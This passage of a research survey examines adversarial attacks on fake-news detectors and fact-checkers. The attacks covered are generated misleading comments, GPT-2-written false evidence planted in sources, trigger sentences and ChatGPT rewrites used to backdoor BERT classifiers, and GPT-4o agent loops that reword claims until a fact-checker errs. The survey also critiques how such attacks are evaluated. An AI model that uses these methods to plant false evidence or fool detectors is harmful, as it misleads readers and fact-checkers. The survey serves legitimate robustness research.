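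GEM's results need a similar control. Niewiński and colleagues could have generated claims using required words from the first article instead of the linked one, then tested the same fact-checkers on them. If the fact-checkers had done just as badly, the difficulty of GEM's claims would not have come from mixing two articles.

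## How are generated sentences planted beside an unchanged input?

When GPT-2 writes a new claim around a trigger, the claim often loses the label the attacker wanted. An attacker can reduce that risk by leaving the original text unchanged and placing generated text next to it. The amount of label control needed then depends on what the attacker plants. Comments need almost none, because a comment under a news article can't make the article true or false. Sentences that set off a backdoor sometimes change how people would label the text. Planted evidence works only if it supports a false claim, so the attacker has to control its relation to the claim closely. If a model rewrites the whole text, the risk of losing the label is as high as when it writes a new claim.

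### Comments under a news article

Some fake-news detectors use both an article's text and the comments under it. An attacker who didn't publish the article can't edit it but can post a comment. *MALCOM* (Le, Wang and Lee, 2020) trains a generator to write comments that make a detector label fake news as real, or real news as fake.

The generator is a conditional language model, but a recurrent network rather than GPT-2. Its condition consists of the article and a list of random numbers, so new random numbers give a new comment on the same article. The generator first learns from real comments. Training then lowers the sum of four losses, all with equal weight:

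$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{comments}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{style}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{topic}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{comments}}$ is low when the generator gives real comments a high probability.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{style}}$ comes from another network, which learns to tell generated comments from real ones.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{topic}}$ measures how far the generated comments are from the articles' titles.
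- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}$ is low when the detector gives the target label to the article with the new comment attached.

The attack loss requires white-box access to a detector. Le and colleagues attacked a detector they had no access to by training their own detector and reusing the comments that fooled it.

For an article about why Hollywood no longer casts Renée Zellweger, the generator wrote the comment "why do we need to ruin this season". The comment gives no reason to believe or doubt the article, so a detector that changes a correct verdict because of it has made a mistake. A comment linking to a published correction, however, would be a good reason to change the verdict.

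The researchers tested five types of detector on GossipCop, a collection of celebrity news, and PHEME, a collection of Twitter rumours about nine news events. The table shows how often the detectors classified new articles with no other comments as real. The black-box figures are averages over the five detectors, calculated from the published results.

| Comment added | GossipCop, white-box | GossipCop, black-box | PHEME, white-box | PHEME, black-box |
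|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41.6% | 54.5% | 53.3% | 54.0% |
| Real comment from a similar article | 49.7% | 72.5% | 78.4% | 74.6% |
| Real comment with a universal trigger | 92.9% | 77.0% | 95.1% | 77.2% |
| Generated comment | 98.1% | 92.1% | 96.6% | 86.5% |

The paper does not define the baseline, but it is probably the rate with no comment added. If so, the detectors already gave the target label about half the time, and the generated comments raised that rate by 33 to 57 percentage points. The detectors were also fairly weak, with ordinary accuracy between 61% and 78%, and even a real comment copied from another article labelled "real" often moved them towards that label.

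Universal triggers did almost as well as generated comments against the detector the researchers had used to find them, but much worse than generated comments against other detectors. However, the researchers trained their own detector on the same articles as the detectors under attack, and a real attacker might not have that data.

As a control, Le and colleagues also trained a generator without the attack loss, so that it wrote ordinary comments. The GPT-2 experiments on claims had no such control. On GossipCop, this generator's white-box rate was 43.4%, close to the baseline of 41.6%. Generated text alone therefore had almost no effect on this detector, and the attack loss accounts for nearly all of the rise to 98.1%.

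Removing the style and topic losses instead raised the rate slightly, to 98.6%, but made the comments less relevant to the article. A generator trained only to fool the detector soon began repeating a few words. Ren and colleagues' film-review generator showed a similar pattern, with slightly more success and much worse text.

Le and colleagues asked crowd workers to tell the generated comments from human ones. Workers who judged one comment at a time recognised the generated ones in 61% of 46 responses, which is not significantly better than guessing. But with so few responses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 75%, so readers may still be able to tell the difference. Many real comments are short and careless, which makes them easy to imitate.

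Existing comments weaken the attack. On GossipCop, the generator's success rate stayed at 80% or more if the attacker added at least two comments for every five already there, so an article with 20 real comments would need eight fake ones. The attack also made the white-box detector label real news as fake in about 92% of cases on GossipCop and 95% on PHEME.

### Evidence for a false claim

A fact-checker can also go wrong if someone adds false evidence to the sources it searches. In *Fact-Saboteurs*, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2022) used GPT-2 to write such evidence for FEVER claims. They fine-tuned it on true claims, each followed by a separator and a sentence from Wikipedia that supports the claim. Given a false claim followed by the separator, the fine-tuned model writes a sentence that seems to support the claim.

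Suppose the claim is "The Halden Bridge opened in 1950". GPT-2 might write "The Halden Bridge is a road bridge that opened to traffic in May 1950". The attacker adds this sentence to the fact-checker's sources without deleting the original sentence, which gives 1931 as the opening year.

The sentences GPT-2 generates don't always support the claim it receives, so the researchers also tested a version that filters them. This version generates several sentences for each claim, excludes exact copies of the claim, and keeps the sentences that a separate classifier scores as most likely to support it. The classifier processes one evidence sentence at a time, while the attacked fact-checker retrieves up to five and combines them.

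The attack added only two sentences per claim. These are the fact-checker's accuracies, measured against the original labels:

| Original label | No attack | GPT-2 evidence | GPT-2 evidence with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFUTES | 71.2% | 61.2% | 42.0% |
| NOT ENOUGH INFO | 72.4% | 60.5% | 32.2% |

Filtering roughly tripled the drop in accuracy, partly because the fact-checker retrieved 85.7% of the filtered sentences, compared with 70.1% without filtering. It probably retrieved more of them because they were closer to the claim. The filter also removes sentences that take the wrong side. Abdelnabi and Fritz found that GPT-2 sometimes generates evidence that refutes a claim containing a negation. So an attacker who plants evidence has to control whether it supports the claim, much as an attacker who writes claims has to control their labels.

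What counts as an error here is also uncertain. Planting a sentence doesn't change when the bridge opened, but it does change the evidence, which a FEVER label depends on. For example, the claim "The Halden Bridge has a steel frame" starts out as NOT ENOUGH INFO. After someone plants "The Halden Bridge is a steel truss bridge", SUPPORTS is the correct label for the evidence the classifier receives, and the fact-checker's error is relying on the source of that evidence.

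The evidence on the 1950 claim is contradictory, and FEVER has no label for that. Abdelnabi and Fritz argue that a good fact-checker would compare the sources instead of accepting the one that agrees with the claim. They point out that current models were not trained on contradictory evidence.

They also tried to turn supported claims into refuted ones. They wrote false counterclaims by hand for 150 supported claims, and GPT-2 wrote evidence for the counterclaims. One original claim was that Fox 2000 Pictures released the film *Soul Food*. GPT-2 produced three sentences that credited Columbia Pictures and gave release dates in 2012, 2009 and 2004. The fact-checker still output SUPPORTS, although its confidence fell from 0.96 to 0.86.

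This attack had little success overall, partly because the generated evidence didn't always contradict the original claim. When the researchers removed the real evidence, accuracy on the 150 claims fell from 91.3% to 42.0%. Adding the generated evidence in its place raised accuracy to 52.6%, so some of the sentences meant to refute the claims must have helped the fact-checker confirm them.

With universal triggers, it was easy to push a classifier away from SUPPORTS and hard to push it towards that label. With planted evidence, the reverse is true. Abdelnabi and Fritz suspect that the fact-checker looks for any sentence that agrees with the claim and gives little weight to those that disagree. That would explain both results, because adding a word to the claim can spoil a match with the evidence, while planting a sentence can supply a new one.

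An attacker who can replace the original evidence can attack supported claims more effectively. The program gives the original sentence to the fine-tuned GPT-2 as a prompt, then keeps the output that the search model ranks as least relevant to the claim. Replacing the evidence with this output lowered accuracy on supported claims from 89.0% to 29.9%. Across supported and refuted claims combined, most of the changed answers became NOT ENOUGH INFO, which is often correct once the relevant facts are gone.

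The generator was more effective with less training. When it was trained on only 10% of the data, the filtered attack reduced average accuracy on REFUTES and NOT ENOUGH INFO claims to 25.1%, compared with 37.1% when it was trained on all the data. The generator with less training wrote simpler sentences that supported the claim more directly, while the fully trained one wrote more varied sentences that looked more like Wikipedia. The attack still worked when the claim was reworded, which matters because an attacker can't know how someone will phrase a claim when checking it.

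Abdelnabi and Fritz compare their method with an earlier attack by Du and colleagues, who used Grover, a language model that writes news articles. Grover's articles lowered accuracy to 42.4% on REFUTES claims and 15.5% on NOT ENOUGH INFO claims. But that attack added ten paragraphs per claim instead of two sentences, and in about 20% of cases Grover copied the claim.

In their 2025 survey, Liu and colleagues describe Fact2Fiction, a newer attack on fact-checkers that split a claim into smaller claims and check each one. The attack splits the claim in a similar way and writes false evidence for the parts. It also uses the explanations that the fact-checker gives to help readers understand its verdicts, since these can show an attacker which evidence to fake.

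### Sentences that set off a backdoor

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Unlike a universal trigger, which the attacker has to find, a backdoor trigger can be any words the attacker chooses. In *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used GPT-2 to hide such words in ordinary-looking sentences. The attacker retrains a public language model, such as BERT, on correctly labelled normal texts and mislabelled texts containing the trigger. The attacker then publishes the model for other people to build classifiers on.

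The generator has to write a sentence that contains the required words and fits the text around it. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 for this on a fixed format, as follows:

1. They took about 2 million pairs of neighbouring sentences from web pages.
2. In each pair, they chose one sentence at random as the target and used the other as context.
3. They picked two to five words from the target as required words.
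4. They replaced those words in the target with numbered placeholders.
5. They trained GPT-2 to write the target from the context and the required words.

Because the target could be either sentence of the pair, the generator learned to write a sentence that comes before its context as well as one that comes after it. In the paper's example, the trigger is the combination of "Alice" and "Bob":

| Part | Text |
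|---|---|
| Context | The new TV series is so popular on Netflix. |
| Required words | 1: Bob; 2: Alice |
| GPT-2's output | (word 2)'s boyfriend (word 1) is a great fit for this series. |
| Final sentence | Alice's boyfriend Bob is a great fit for this series. |

For each required word, GPT-2 chooses only the position. The program then inserts the word, so GPT-2 can't misspell it or replace it with a synonym. If an attempt fails, the program tries again. Zhang and colleagues use the same sentence to illustrate both the training data and the output, so the example shows the format but not how well the generator handles new words.

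Some of the other examples make little sense. In a passage about the Super Bowl, one generated sentence has a football executive waiting "until we see the potato in the uniform". The sentence is grammatical and mentions uniforms, as the passage does, but a careful reader would notice that the potato doesn't belong there.

Zhang and colleagues compared these sentences with a simpler attack that inserts the trigger words at random places in the text. Both attacks planted a backdoor in BERT and targeted a classifier of toxic comments. The table shows how often the classifier gave the target label when the person building it had trained only the final part:

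| Direction | Trigger | Generated sentence | Random insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign to toxic | Noun | 99.3% | 49.0% |
| Benign to toxic | Noun and verb | 94.8% | 93.0% |
| Benign to toxic | Noun and adjective | 94.5% | 82.3% |
| Toxic to benign | Noun | 98.5% | 71.0% |
| Toxic to benign | Noun and verb | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Toxic to benign | Noun and adjective | 97.3% | 97.8% |

The researchers conclude that random insertion is much less effective, but the table supports this mainly for single nouns. With two words, generated sentences have a clear advantage in only one of the four comparisons. The advantage is more consistent when the attacked system answers questions about a passage. On this task, generated sentences succeeded in 83.0% to 92.5% of cases with BERT, compared with 69.4% to 72.2% for random insertion.

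Zhang and colleagues suggest that a whole sentence makes the trigger easier for the model to learn. They wanted the backdoor to respond only when both words of a noun and verb pair were present. Without extra training for this, BERT correctly classified only 57% of texts whose generated sentence contained just one of the words. Adding training examples with only one trigger word and the correct label raised accuracy on such texts to 94%. Before that training, BERT may have been responding to the single word, or it may have learned to recognise GPT-2's writing, which could help explain why a whole sentence is easier to learn. Testing generated sentences with neither word would distinguish between these two possibilities.

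To measure fluency, Zhang and colleagues showed crowd workers 20 pairs of sentences from each source and asked them to rate the second sentence from 1 to 5. At least 20 people rated each sentence.

| Source of the second sentence | Fluency | Fit with the context |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.77 | 2.98 |
| Original text with random edits | 2.81 | – |
| Ordinary GPT-2 | 3.67 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 trained to include required words | 3.84 | 3.54 |

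The small differences in fluency between the original text and the two versions of GPT-2 mean little with only 20 sentences from each source. The context scores are stranger, because workers thought the real next sentence fitted worse than either generated one. They may have rewarded GPT-2 because it tends to stay close to the topic, while a real writer often moves on to a new point. A high score therefore suggests that a sentence won't look out of place, but not that it makes sense.

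The planted sentence is supposed to leave the correct label unchanged. In one example, the program inserted a sentence about Alice and a locked safe into a comment that threatens to kill Wikipedia. The threat remains, so the comment is still toxic. Zhang and colleagues tested this more generally by asking crowd workers whether the added sentence would change their answer. They would have changed it in 16% of cases for toxicity and 21% for questions about a passage.

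These figures are lower than the roughly four in ten GPT-2 claims that missed their intended label in Atanasova and colleagues' study, although the two studies measured different things. They are still too high to count every successful attack as a classifier error. Workers might also have changed some answers because they read an extra sentence, whatever it said, or because they were asked to reconsider. Adding ordinary sentences to some of the texts would have shown how often that happens.

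### Rewriting as the trigger

An attacker doesn't need a secret word if the classifier can learn to recognise a language model's writing. In *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT's rewriting as the trigger. They had ChatGPT rewrite about 30% of the training texts from the class they wanted to attack, and gave the rewritten texts the target label. A classifier trained on this data learns to give that label to text that ChatGPT has rewritten. To use the backdoor, the attacker has ChatGPT rewrite a new text in the same way.

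The attack worked well on BERT, especially for longer texts. But its success fell when the researchers trained the classifier for three more rounds on clean data:

| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Success | Success after clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 19.3 | 90.2% | 56.1% |
| AG News (news topics) | 38.4 | 98.2% | 84.7% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 78.5 | 99.4% | 92.8% |
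| Yelp (business reviews) | 135.6 | 99.5% | 96.5% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231.1 | 99.5% | 88.0% |

The results on SST-2 were probably weaker because its texts are short, which gives ChatGPT less room to leave a recognisable style. The backdoor also lowered accuracy on ordinary SST-2 reviews from 91.9% to 86.4%, which might make the person training the classifier suspicious. Accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points on the other datasets. By comparison, a backdoor triggered by rare strings such as "cf" still worked almost every time after the clean training, but those strings are much easier to spot.

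Users could also set off this backdoor by accident. If someone asks ChatGPT to polish a negative review, the classifier might label the result positive. Zhang and colleagues use two-word triggers to prevent such accidents, but anyone who uses ChatGPT could activate a trigger based on its style.

This attack rewrites the whole text, so it depends on the rewrite keeping the original label. Li and colleagues told ChatGPT to preserve the sentiment and keep a similar length while using very different wording. In one example, a customer complains that a ring sold as silver turned their finger green. ChatGPT kept the complaint but wrote "my digit acquired a green hue", a phrase few customers would use.

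This awkwardness did not show up in the automatic scores. The rewritten SST-2 reviews looked more fluent than the human originals, with an average perplexity of 76.6 under the scoring model, compared with 234.9, and fewer grammatical errors. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their tests of how natural the texts seem rely mostly on such scores and that independent human evaluation is still needed.

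The success rate also doesn't show whether a rewrite keeps its original label. The researchers also tried rewriting the texts with BART, which they used to summarise them. For the same ring review, BART produced text that began "It was not to be. Not like it was." and no longer mentioned the ring, the silver or the green finger. BART's rewrites still fooled the classifier 98.7% of the time on Amazon reviews.

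## How much of a measured drop is the classifier's own error?

When a program scores an attack against the intended labels, a generator can appear to have a high success rate against a classifier simply because many of its texts don't match those labels.

### Correct answers that count as errors

Suppose a generator writes 100 film reviews that should all be positive, and careful readers agree that 80 of them are. The classifier calls 10% of those 80 negative. The other 20 reviews are really negative, and the classifier calls 20% of them positive. These numbers are invented:

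| True label | Reviews | Classifier answers positive | Classifier answers negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Negative | 20 | 4 | 16 |

The classifier's output differs from the intended label on 8 + 16 = 24 reviews, so the attack's apparent success rate is 24%. In 16 of those 24 cases the classifier is correct and the intended label is wrong, so two thirds of the apparent success is label noise. The classifier's error rate on the valid reviews is 10%.

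In general, let $q$ be the label fidelity, $e$ the classifier's error rate on texts that have the intended label, and $r$ the share of the remaining texts to which it gives the intended label anyway. The measured error is

$$m = q\,e + (1-q)(1-r)$$

With two labels, a perfect classifier has $e = 0$ and $r = 0$, so its measured error is $1 - q$. If the label fidelity $q$ is 60%, an attack on this classifier will appear to succeed 40% of the time. Lower fidelity raises the measured error whenever the classifier gives the intended label more often to texts that match it than to texts that don't, as any useful classifier does.

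Researchers who know $q$ and $r$ can work back to the real error rate:

$$e = \frac{m - (1-q)(1-r)}{q}$$

In the example, this gives (0.24 − 0.16) / 0.8 = 0.10. The result is sensitive to small mistakes in $q$. If the researchers read only a few reviews and estimated the fidelity at 70% instead of 80%, the formula would give an error rate of zero.

With three labels, the noise term $(1-q)(1-r)$ can include some real errors, because the classifier's answer may match neither the intended label nor the true one. The term is therefore the most that label noise can contribute.

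In the FEVER study by Atanasova and colleagues, about 60% of GPT-2's claims probably matched their intended labels. The researchers seem to have scored the classifier against their annotators' labels instead, which avoids counting mislabeled claims as classifier errors but makes the result depend on how reliable the annotators were.

### When people relabel the texts

The largest human check of published attacks used edited texts, where the original label should be easiest to preserve. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) asked 378 people to judge original and edited reviews of films and services. The edited reviews came from nine word-replacement attacks, and every edited review had fooled a sentiment classifier. Participants first read each review without seeing the other version, labelled it positive or negative, and said whether they thought a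 computer had altered it.

| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| All attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| No attack | 88.8% | 21.4% |

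Readers disagreed with the original label on 28% of the edited reviews, but they also disagreed with it on 11% of the unedited ones. If they misread both kinds equally often, the share $s$ of reviews whose sentiment really reversed follows from

$$0.888\,(1-s) + 0.112\,s = 0.719$$

which gives about 22%. The same calculation gives 43% for BAE and CLARE and 4% for TextFooler.

The edits may instead have made some reviews so unclear that readers guessed. If half the guesses were right, about 44% of the edited reviews would have to be unclear to produce the same result. The edits probably reversed some reviews and made others unclear, and an unclear review is no better evidence of a classifier error than a reversed one.

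Participants in the study by Morris and colleagues doubted that TextFooler's edits preserved meaning. That can be true alongside TextFooler's good result, because an edit can change what a review says without changing whether it is favourable. TextFooler's success rate fell sharply when Morris and colleagues set stricter limits on how much an edit could change the meaning. Those limits probably removed many edits that had left the correct label unchanged.

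Morris and colleagues also showed that loose standards can make an attack look better. TextFooler had a higher published success rate than GeneticAttack, but the two attacks used different limits on their edits. Under the same limits, GeneticAttack's search method succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler's on film reviews, at 95.0% versus 91.1% with loose limits and 12.0% versus 10.6% with strict ones. Researchers could make the same mistake when comparing two generators with different label fidelity.

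### Label fidelity in generated training data

Researchers who generate training data for classifiers also need texts with the right label, and some have measured how often they get them. Kumar, Choudhary and Cho (2020), in *Data Augmentation Using Pre-trained Transformer Models*, fine-tuned several language models on ten examples per class, with the label in front of each example. GPT-2 often lost the label when it received nothing else, so they also gave it the first three words of a real example. A separate classifier then judged whether the new texts had the requested label:

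| Generator | Film-review sentiment | Voice-assistant requests | Question types |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, continuing from three words | 68.3% | 92.5% | 60.8% |
| BART, filling in missing passages | 90.7% | 93.0% | 80.2% |
| BERT, filling in missing words | 96.7% | 97.8% | 94.3% |

GPT-2's 68.3% is not far above the 50% expected by chance with two sentiment labels. Kumar and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 writes coherent text but does not preserve the label well.

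The comparison favours BERT and BART because they keep much of a correctly labelled sentence. The judging classifier had also trained on the sentences they started from, so it may have recognised near copies. That would explain why BERT's sentiment score is higher than the classifier's 91.9% accuracy on unseen reviews. GPT-2's result is also specific to very small training sets, whereas an attacker using FEVER would have thousands of claims per label.

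More recent work reports higher fidelity, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. In *FaMTEB* (2025), people checked samples from Persian datasets written by a language model, and in most of the datasets over 90% of the labels were correct. *Label-Consistent Data Generation for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis Using LLM Agents* (2026) generated sentences that express a given opinion about a given feature, such as a restaurant's service. Adding verification steps produced more sentences with the intended labels than prompting alone, according to an automatic judge that had no part in writing them.

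Some checks are less independent. *Augmenting Human-Annotated Training Data with Large Language Model Generation and Distillation* (2025) had a GPT model write adequate and inadequate answers to a question, then grade them using the same rubric. The grades matched the intended labels in 92% to 96% of cases. But if the model misapplied the rubric when writing an answer, it could make the same error when grading it, and the grade would still match the intended label.

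Even 90% fidelity is too low to measure a good classifier's error without relabelling. Suppose the classifier errs on 5% of the valid texts and is always right about the invalid ones, which then count as errors because their labels are wrong. Its measured error would be 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%, and more than two thirds of that would come from the wrong labels.

### Trade-offs between strength, label and fluency

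A stronger trigger is more likely to change a text's meaning. Suppose label fidelity is 90% with a mild trigger and 60% with a strong one. In both cases, the classifier errs on 15% of the valid texts and gives the intended label to 20% of the others. The measured success rate is then 21.5% for the mild trigger and 41% for the strong one. The strong trigger looks almost twice as effective, although the classifier's error rate on valid texts is the same.

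Limits on meaning reduce an attack's success far more than limits on grammar do. When Morris and colleagues removed their strict version of TextFooler's limit on how much a replacement word could differ in meaning from the original, its success rate on film reviews rose from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SentAttack*, found a similar pattern when they attacked a search model by adding text to passages and swapping in synonyms. Requiring closer synonyms reduced the share of passages that reached the top 1,000 results from 64.7% to 38.4%.

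Filtering the finished texts has a different drawback, because a filter that keeps only texts with a clear label tends to keep typical ones, which the attacked classifier is also likely to get right. *Data Augmentation in Natural Language Processing* (2021) warns that filtering GPT-2's output with a classifier can severely reduce its diversity.

*When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) gives a related reason not to judge generated texts only one at a time. A language model scored 16,000 generated patent texts for plausibility, novelty and fit with the requested labels. Each generator's average score correlated only weakly with the performance of classifiers trained on its texts (r = 0.24). The paper's explanation is that training also depends on how varied the collection is. An attack needs variety too, because a collection of safe, similar texts will test few of the classifier's weaknesses.

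Required words make it harder to write a sentence that is both natural and true. Atanasova and colleagues supplied "someone" as one of the triggers for evidence that names the two creators of the sitcom *The Suite Life of Zack & Cody*. GPT-2 invented an implausible detail, writing that the show "was created by someone who never had the chance to work in television". This did little harm because the intended label was NOT ENOUGH INFO, but the same invention would have made a claim meant to be SUPPORTS unusable.

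Fluency and label fidelity can also conflict. BAE and CLARE use a language model to choose words that fit the surrounding sentence. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, readers found these methods' edits less suspicious than most, but the edits preserved the original sentiment least often. "Dull" and "brilliant" fit equally well in "a ___ film", so choosing a word for its fit may reverse the sentiment. The conflict isn't inevitable, because FGA's edits were the least suspicious of all and still preserved the label in most cases.

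### Perplexity and similarity scores

Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a text, so one stray word makes little difference. Take a claim of ten tokens with a perplexity of 12, and add a word to which the language model gives a probability of 0.01. If the other probabilities stay the same, the new perplexity is

$$\exp\left(\frac{10 \ln 12 + \ln 100}{11}\right) \approx 14.6$$

In a review of 100 tokens, the same word would raise the perplexity only from 12 to about 12.3.

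In Atanasova and colleagues' tests, adding triggers to claims raised average perplexity by about one point, while the standard deviations were about 46 and 55. Perplexity therefore varies far more between ordinary claims than it changes when a trigger is added. Some triggers lowered the average. Putting "neither" in front of supported claims reduced it from 12.22 to 11.51, so a filter that selects for low perplexity would pick the damaged claims over the originals.

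*Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still suggests using perplexity under a strong model to find low-quality sentences. This may catch gibberish but would probably miss a single misplaced word.

Grammar checkers also miss many of the errors that readers notice. In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants saw grammar errors in 38.9% of the edited reviews, while an automatic checker found them in 17.7%. When an attack changed more words, the checker found more errors but participants reported fewer.

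Similarity scores are meant to catch changes in meaning, but they can miss a negation. In Atanasova and colleagues' tests, claims with "didn" in front had an average similarity of 4.99 to the originals, higher than claims with "about" (4.83) or "investors" (4.92). Claims with "never" averaged 4.27 on a scale where 5 is meant to be the maximum, so that average would have passed a cut-off of 4. Each altered claim shares most of its words with the original, and the score seems to reflect that overlap more than the effect of the added word.

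People can make the same mistake if researchers ask them the wrong question. Morris and colleagues warn that participants may call two sentences "similar" because only a few words differ, even if the meanings conflict. They recommend asking whether the change preserves the meaning. If a generated claim has no original, researchers have to ask whether the evidence supports it, refutes it or does neither.

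### Filters that make the same mistakes

A label filter that shares the attacked classifier's mistakes can distort the results badly, and its accuracy alone doesn't reveal the problem.

Of the same 100 reviews, 80 are valid. Two filters could each keep 72 of the valid reviews and 6 of the invalid ones, which makes them equally accurate. The first filter's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. The second filter discards 6 of the 8 valid reviews that fool the classifier and keeps all 4 invalid reviews that the classifier also calls positive.

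| Filter | Reviews kept | Valid reviews that fool the classifier | Correct answers counted as errors | Measured error | Error on valid reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 8 | 16 | 24% | 10% |
| Unrelated mistakes | 78 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 15.4% | 10% |
| Shared mistakes | 78 | 2 | 2 | 5.1% | 2.8% |

The first filter removes much of the noise without changing the real error rate. The second makes the classifier look much more reliable than it is, and half of the few remaining successes are still noise.

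Atanasova and colleagues' filter may have had this problem, because SNLI and FEVER share a bias about negations. The researchers could have labelled some of the rejected claims to find out how often it mattered.

### Human labels and language-model judges

Careful human labels are the best available standard, but they are also noisy. Krippendorff's alpha, which was only 0.38 for the labels in Atanasova and colleagues' study, compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement $D_e$ expected by chance:

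$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

If the annotators used the three labels in the same proportions as the published counts, chance disagreement would be about 63%. An alpha of 0.38 then implies that they disagreed on about 39% of the 312 claims, or roughly 120. A third annotator chose those labels, so the classifier's reported performance depends heavily on one person's judgement.

Having several readers label each text can correct careless mistakes. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants gave unedited reviews the dataset's label 88.8% of the time. If three readers of that accuracy made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right about 96.5% of the time. But when a text is ambiguous, readers tend to have trouble with the same words, and a majority vote can hide the ambiguity. It would be better to report contested texts separately.

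If only one person labels each text, the labels can't show how often two people would choose the same category. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) generated 8,827 answers in eight categories and had people check 1,638 of them, with one person labeling each answer. The paper correctly describes its results as agreement between people and the language model.

Many recent studies use language models as judges because they are cheaper than people. Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate the fluency of 32 texts from each attack. Their own attack scored 3.77 out of 5 and the strongest earlier attack scored 3.81, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few texts. *Q-FAKER* (2025), which attacks classifiers with controlled generation, cites the view that language models can be more reliable raters than people. But it also used four people to label its texts and judge their meaning and naturalness,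 which allows a comparison.

Judges sometimes agree well with people. *CamoDocs* (2026) had three people check each answer that its language-model judge had marked as correct or incorrect, and the average agreement was 96.43%. However, both the annotators and the judge could see the correct answer. Deciding whether a sentence of evidence supports a strangely worded claim is harder, so a judge needs testing on that task before anyone relies on it.

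The tests should also include texts produced by the attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared language-model judges with human labels on 6,442 responses from attacks on chatbots, and found that the judges considerably overestimated how often the attacks succeeded. Such judges usually agree well with people on standard test sets, but they are more likely to fail on the unusual text that an attack produces.

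A language model can still give a useful warning if it is used with care. *LBA* had GPT-4o recheck film reviews edited by five attacks. GPT-4o had labelled 91.5% of the originals correctly, but the attacks scored only 61% to 66% on the check for altered meaning and 28% to 38% on fluency. This agrees with Dyrmishi and colleagues' finding that many successful edits are neither valid nor natural.

### What a report on an attack should contain

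Liu and colleagues found no common benchmark for attacks on fact-checkers, and little research on whether people notice the attacks. Without a common benchmark, researchers should at least publish the true labels of their generated texts. They should assign these labels without seeing the classifier's answers, which could influence close decisions. If there are too many texts to read, they can label a random sample, provided it includes texts on which the attack failed.

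Researchers should also generate a control set with random words instead of triggers, because classifiers can perform poorly on generated text even without an attack. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) took a classifier of story settings trained on human fiction and tested it on 600 sentences written by language models. Its accuracy was between 77.3% and 85.3% for most combinations of model and language. It did especially badly on malformed sentences because its training data contained only well-formed prose.

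Finally, the success rate should count only valid texts, alongside the number of texts that the researchers discarded. Here is how the earlier example might look with an invented control set:

| | Triggers | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| Generated texts | 100 | 100 |
| Texts with the intended label | 80 | 85 |
| Classifier errors on those texts | 8 | 6 |
| Error rate on valid texts | 10.0% | 7.1% |

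The original success rate of 24% falls to 10%, and the triggers account for only about 3 of those 10 points. Even that effect could be due to chance. Detecting a real difference of that size with 80% probability would require about 1,400 valid texts in each group. Atanasova and colleagues had 156 claims for each set of triggers, enough to detect only a much larger effect.

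## What changes when an instruction-following model writes the attack?

An instruction-following model is a language model trained to carry out requests written in ordinary language. An attacker can ask it to rewrite a claim in a certain way, without fine-tuning a generator or searching for trigger words. The attacker can also show it the classifier's answer and ask for another attempt. In four studies from 2026, rewrites by such models often changed the classifier's answer, but the evidence that the rewrites kept their true labels is more mixed.

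### A condition stated in words

The generator is still a conditional language model. With GPT-2, the condition was a row of fields, and fine-tuning taught the model to continue it. An instruction-following model takes the condition as a written request, which can contain the original claim, the desired change and a list of things to leave alone. If the model also receives its earlier attempts, the next one is a sample from

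$$x^{(t+1)} \sim p\left(x \mid c,\; x^{(1)}, f(x^{(1)}),\; \ldots,\; x^{(t)}, f(x^{(t)})\right)$$

where $c$ is the request and $f(x^{(t)})$ is the attacked classifier's answer to attempt $t$. The model's parameters stay the same, so all its information about the classifier comes from the text in front of it.

Suppose a fact-checker answers SUPPORTS to "The Halden Bridge opened in 1931". An instruction-following model might try "Traffic first crossed the Halden Bridge in 1931", get SUPPORTS again, and then try "The Halden Bridge did not open until 1931". If the answer is now REFUTES, the attack has succeeded, because the claim still gives the same opening year. The fine-tuned GPT-2 generators could not use the fact-checker's answers this way because their input had no field for them.

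Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, divided this work between two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o:

1. The first copy rewrites the claim.
2. A program checks whether the rewrite keeps the meaning and reads well.
3. The attacked fact-checker labels the rewrite true or false, without a confidence score.
4. If a check fails or the fact-checker is still right, the second copy reads the record of earlier attempts and writes new instructions for the first.

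The process stops after ten attempts. *DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a similar loop, also with GPT-4o and at most ten rounds. The program tested its attempts on a stand-in fact-checker, and the researchers then tried the finished claims on other systems. The program could choose among ten ways of rewriting a claim. Some make a web search harder, for example by describing a person instead of naming them. Others complicate the reasoning with double negatives or irrelevant facts, or turn a simple fact into one that takes several steps to check.

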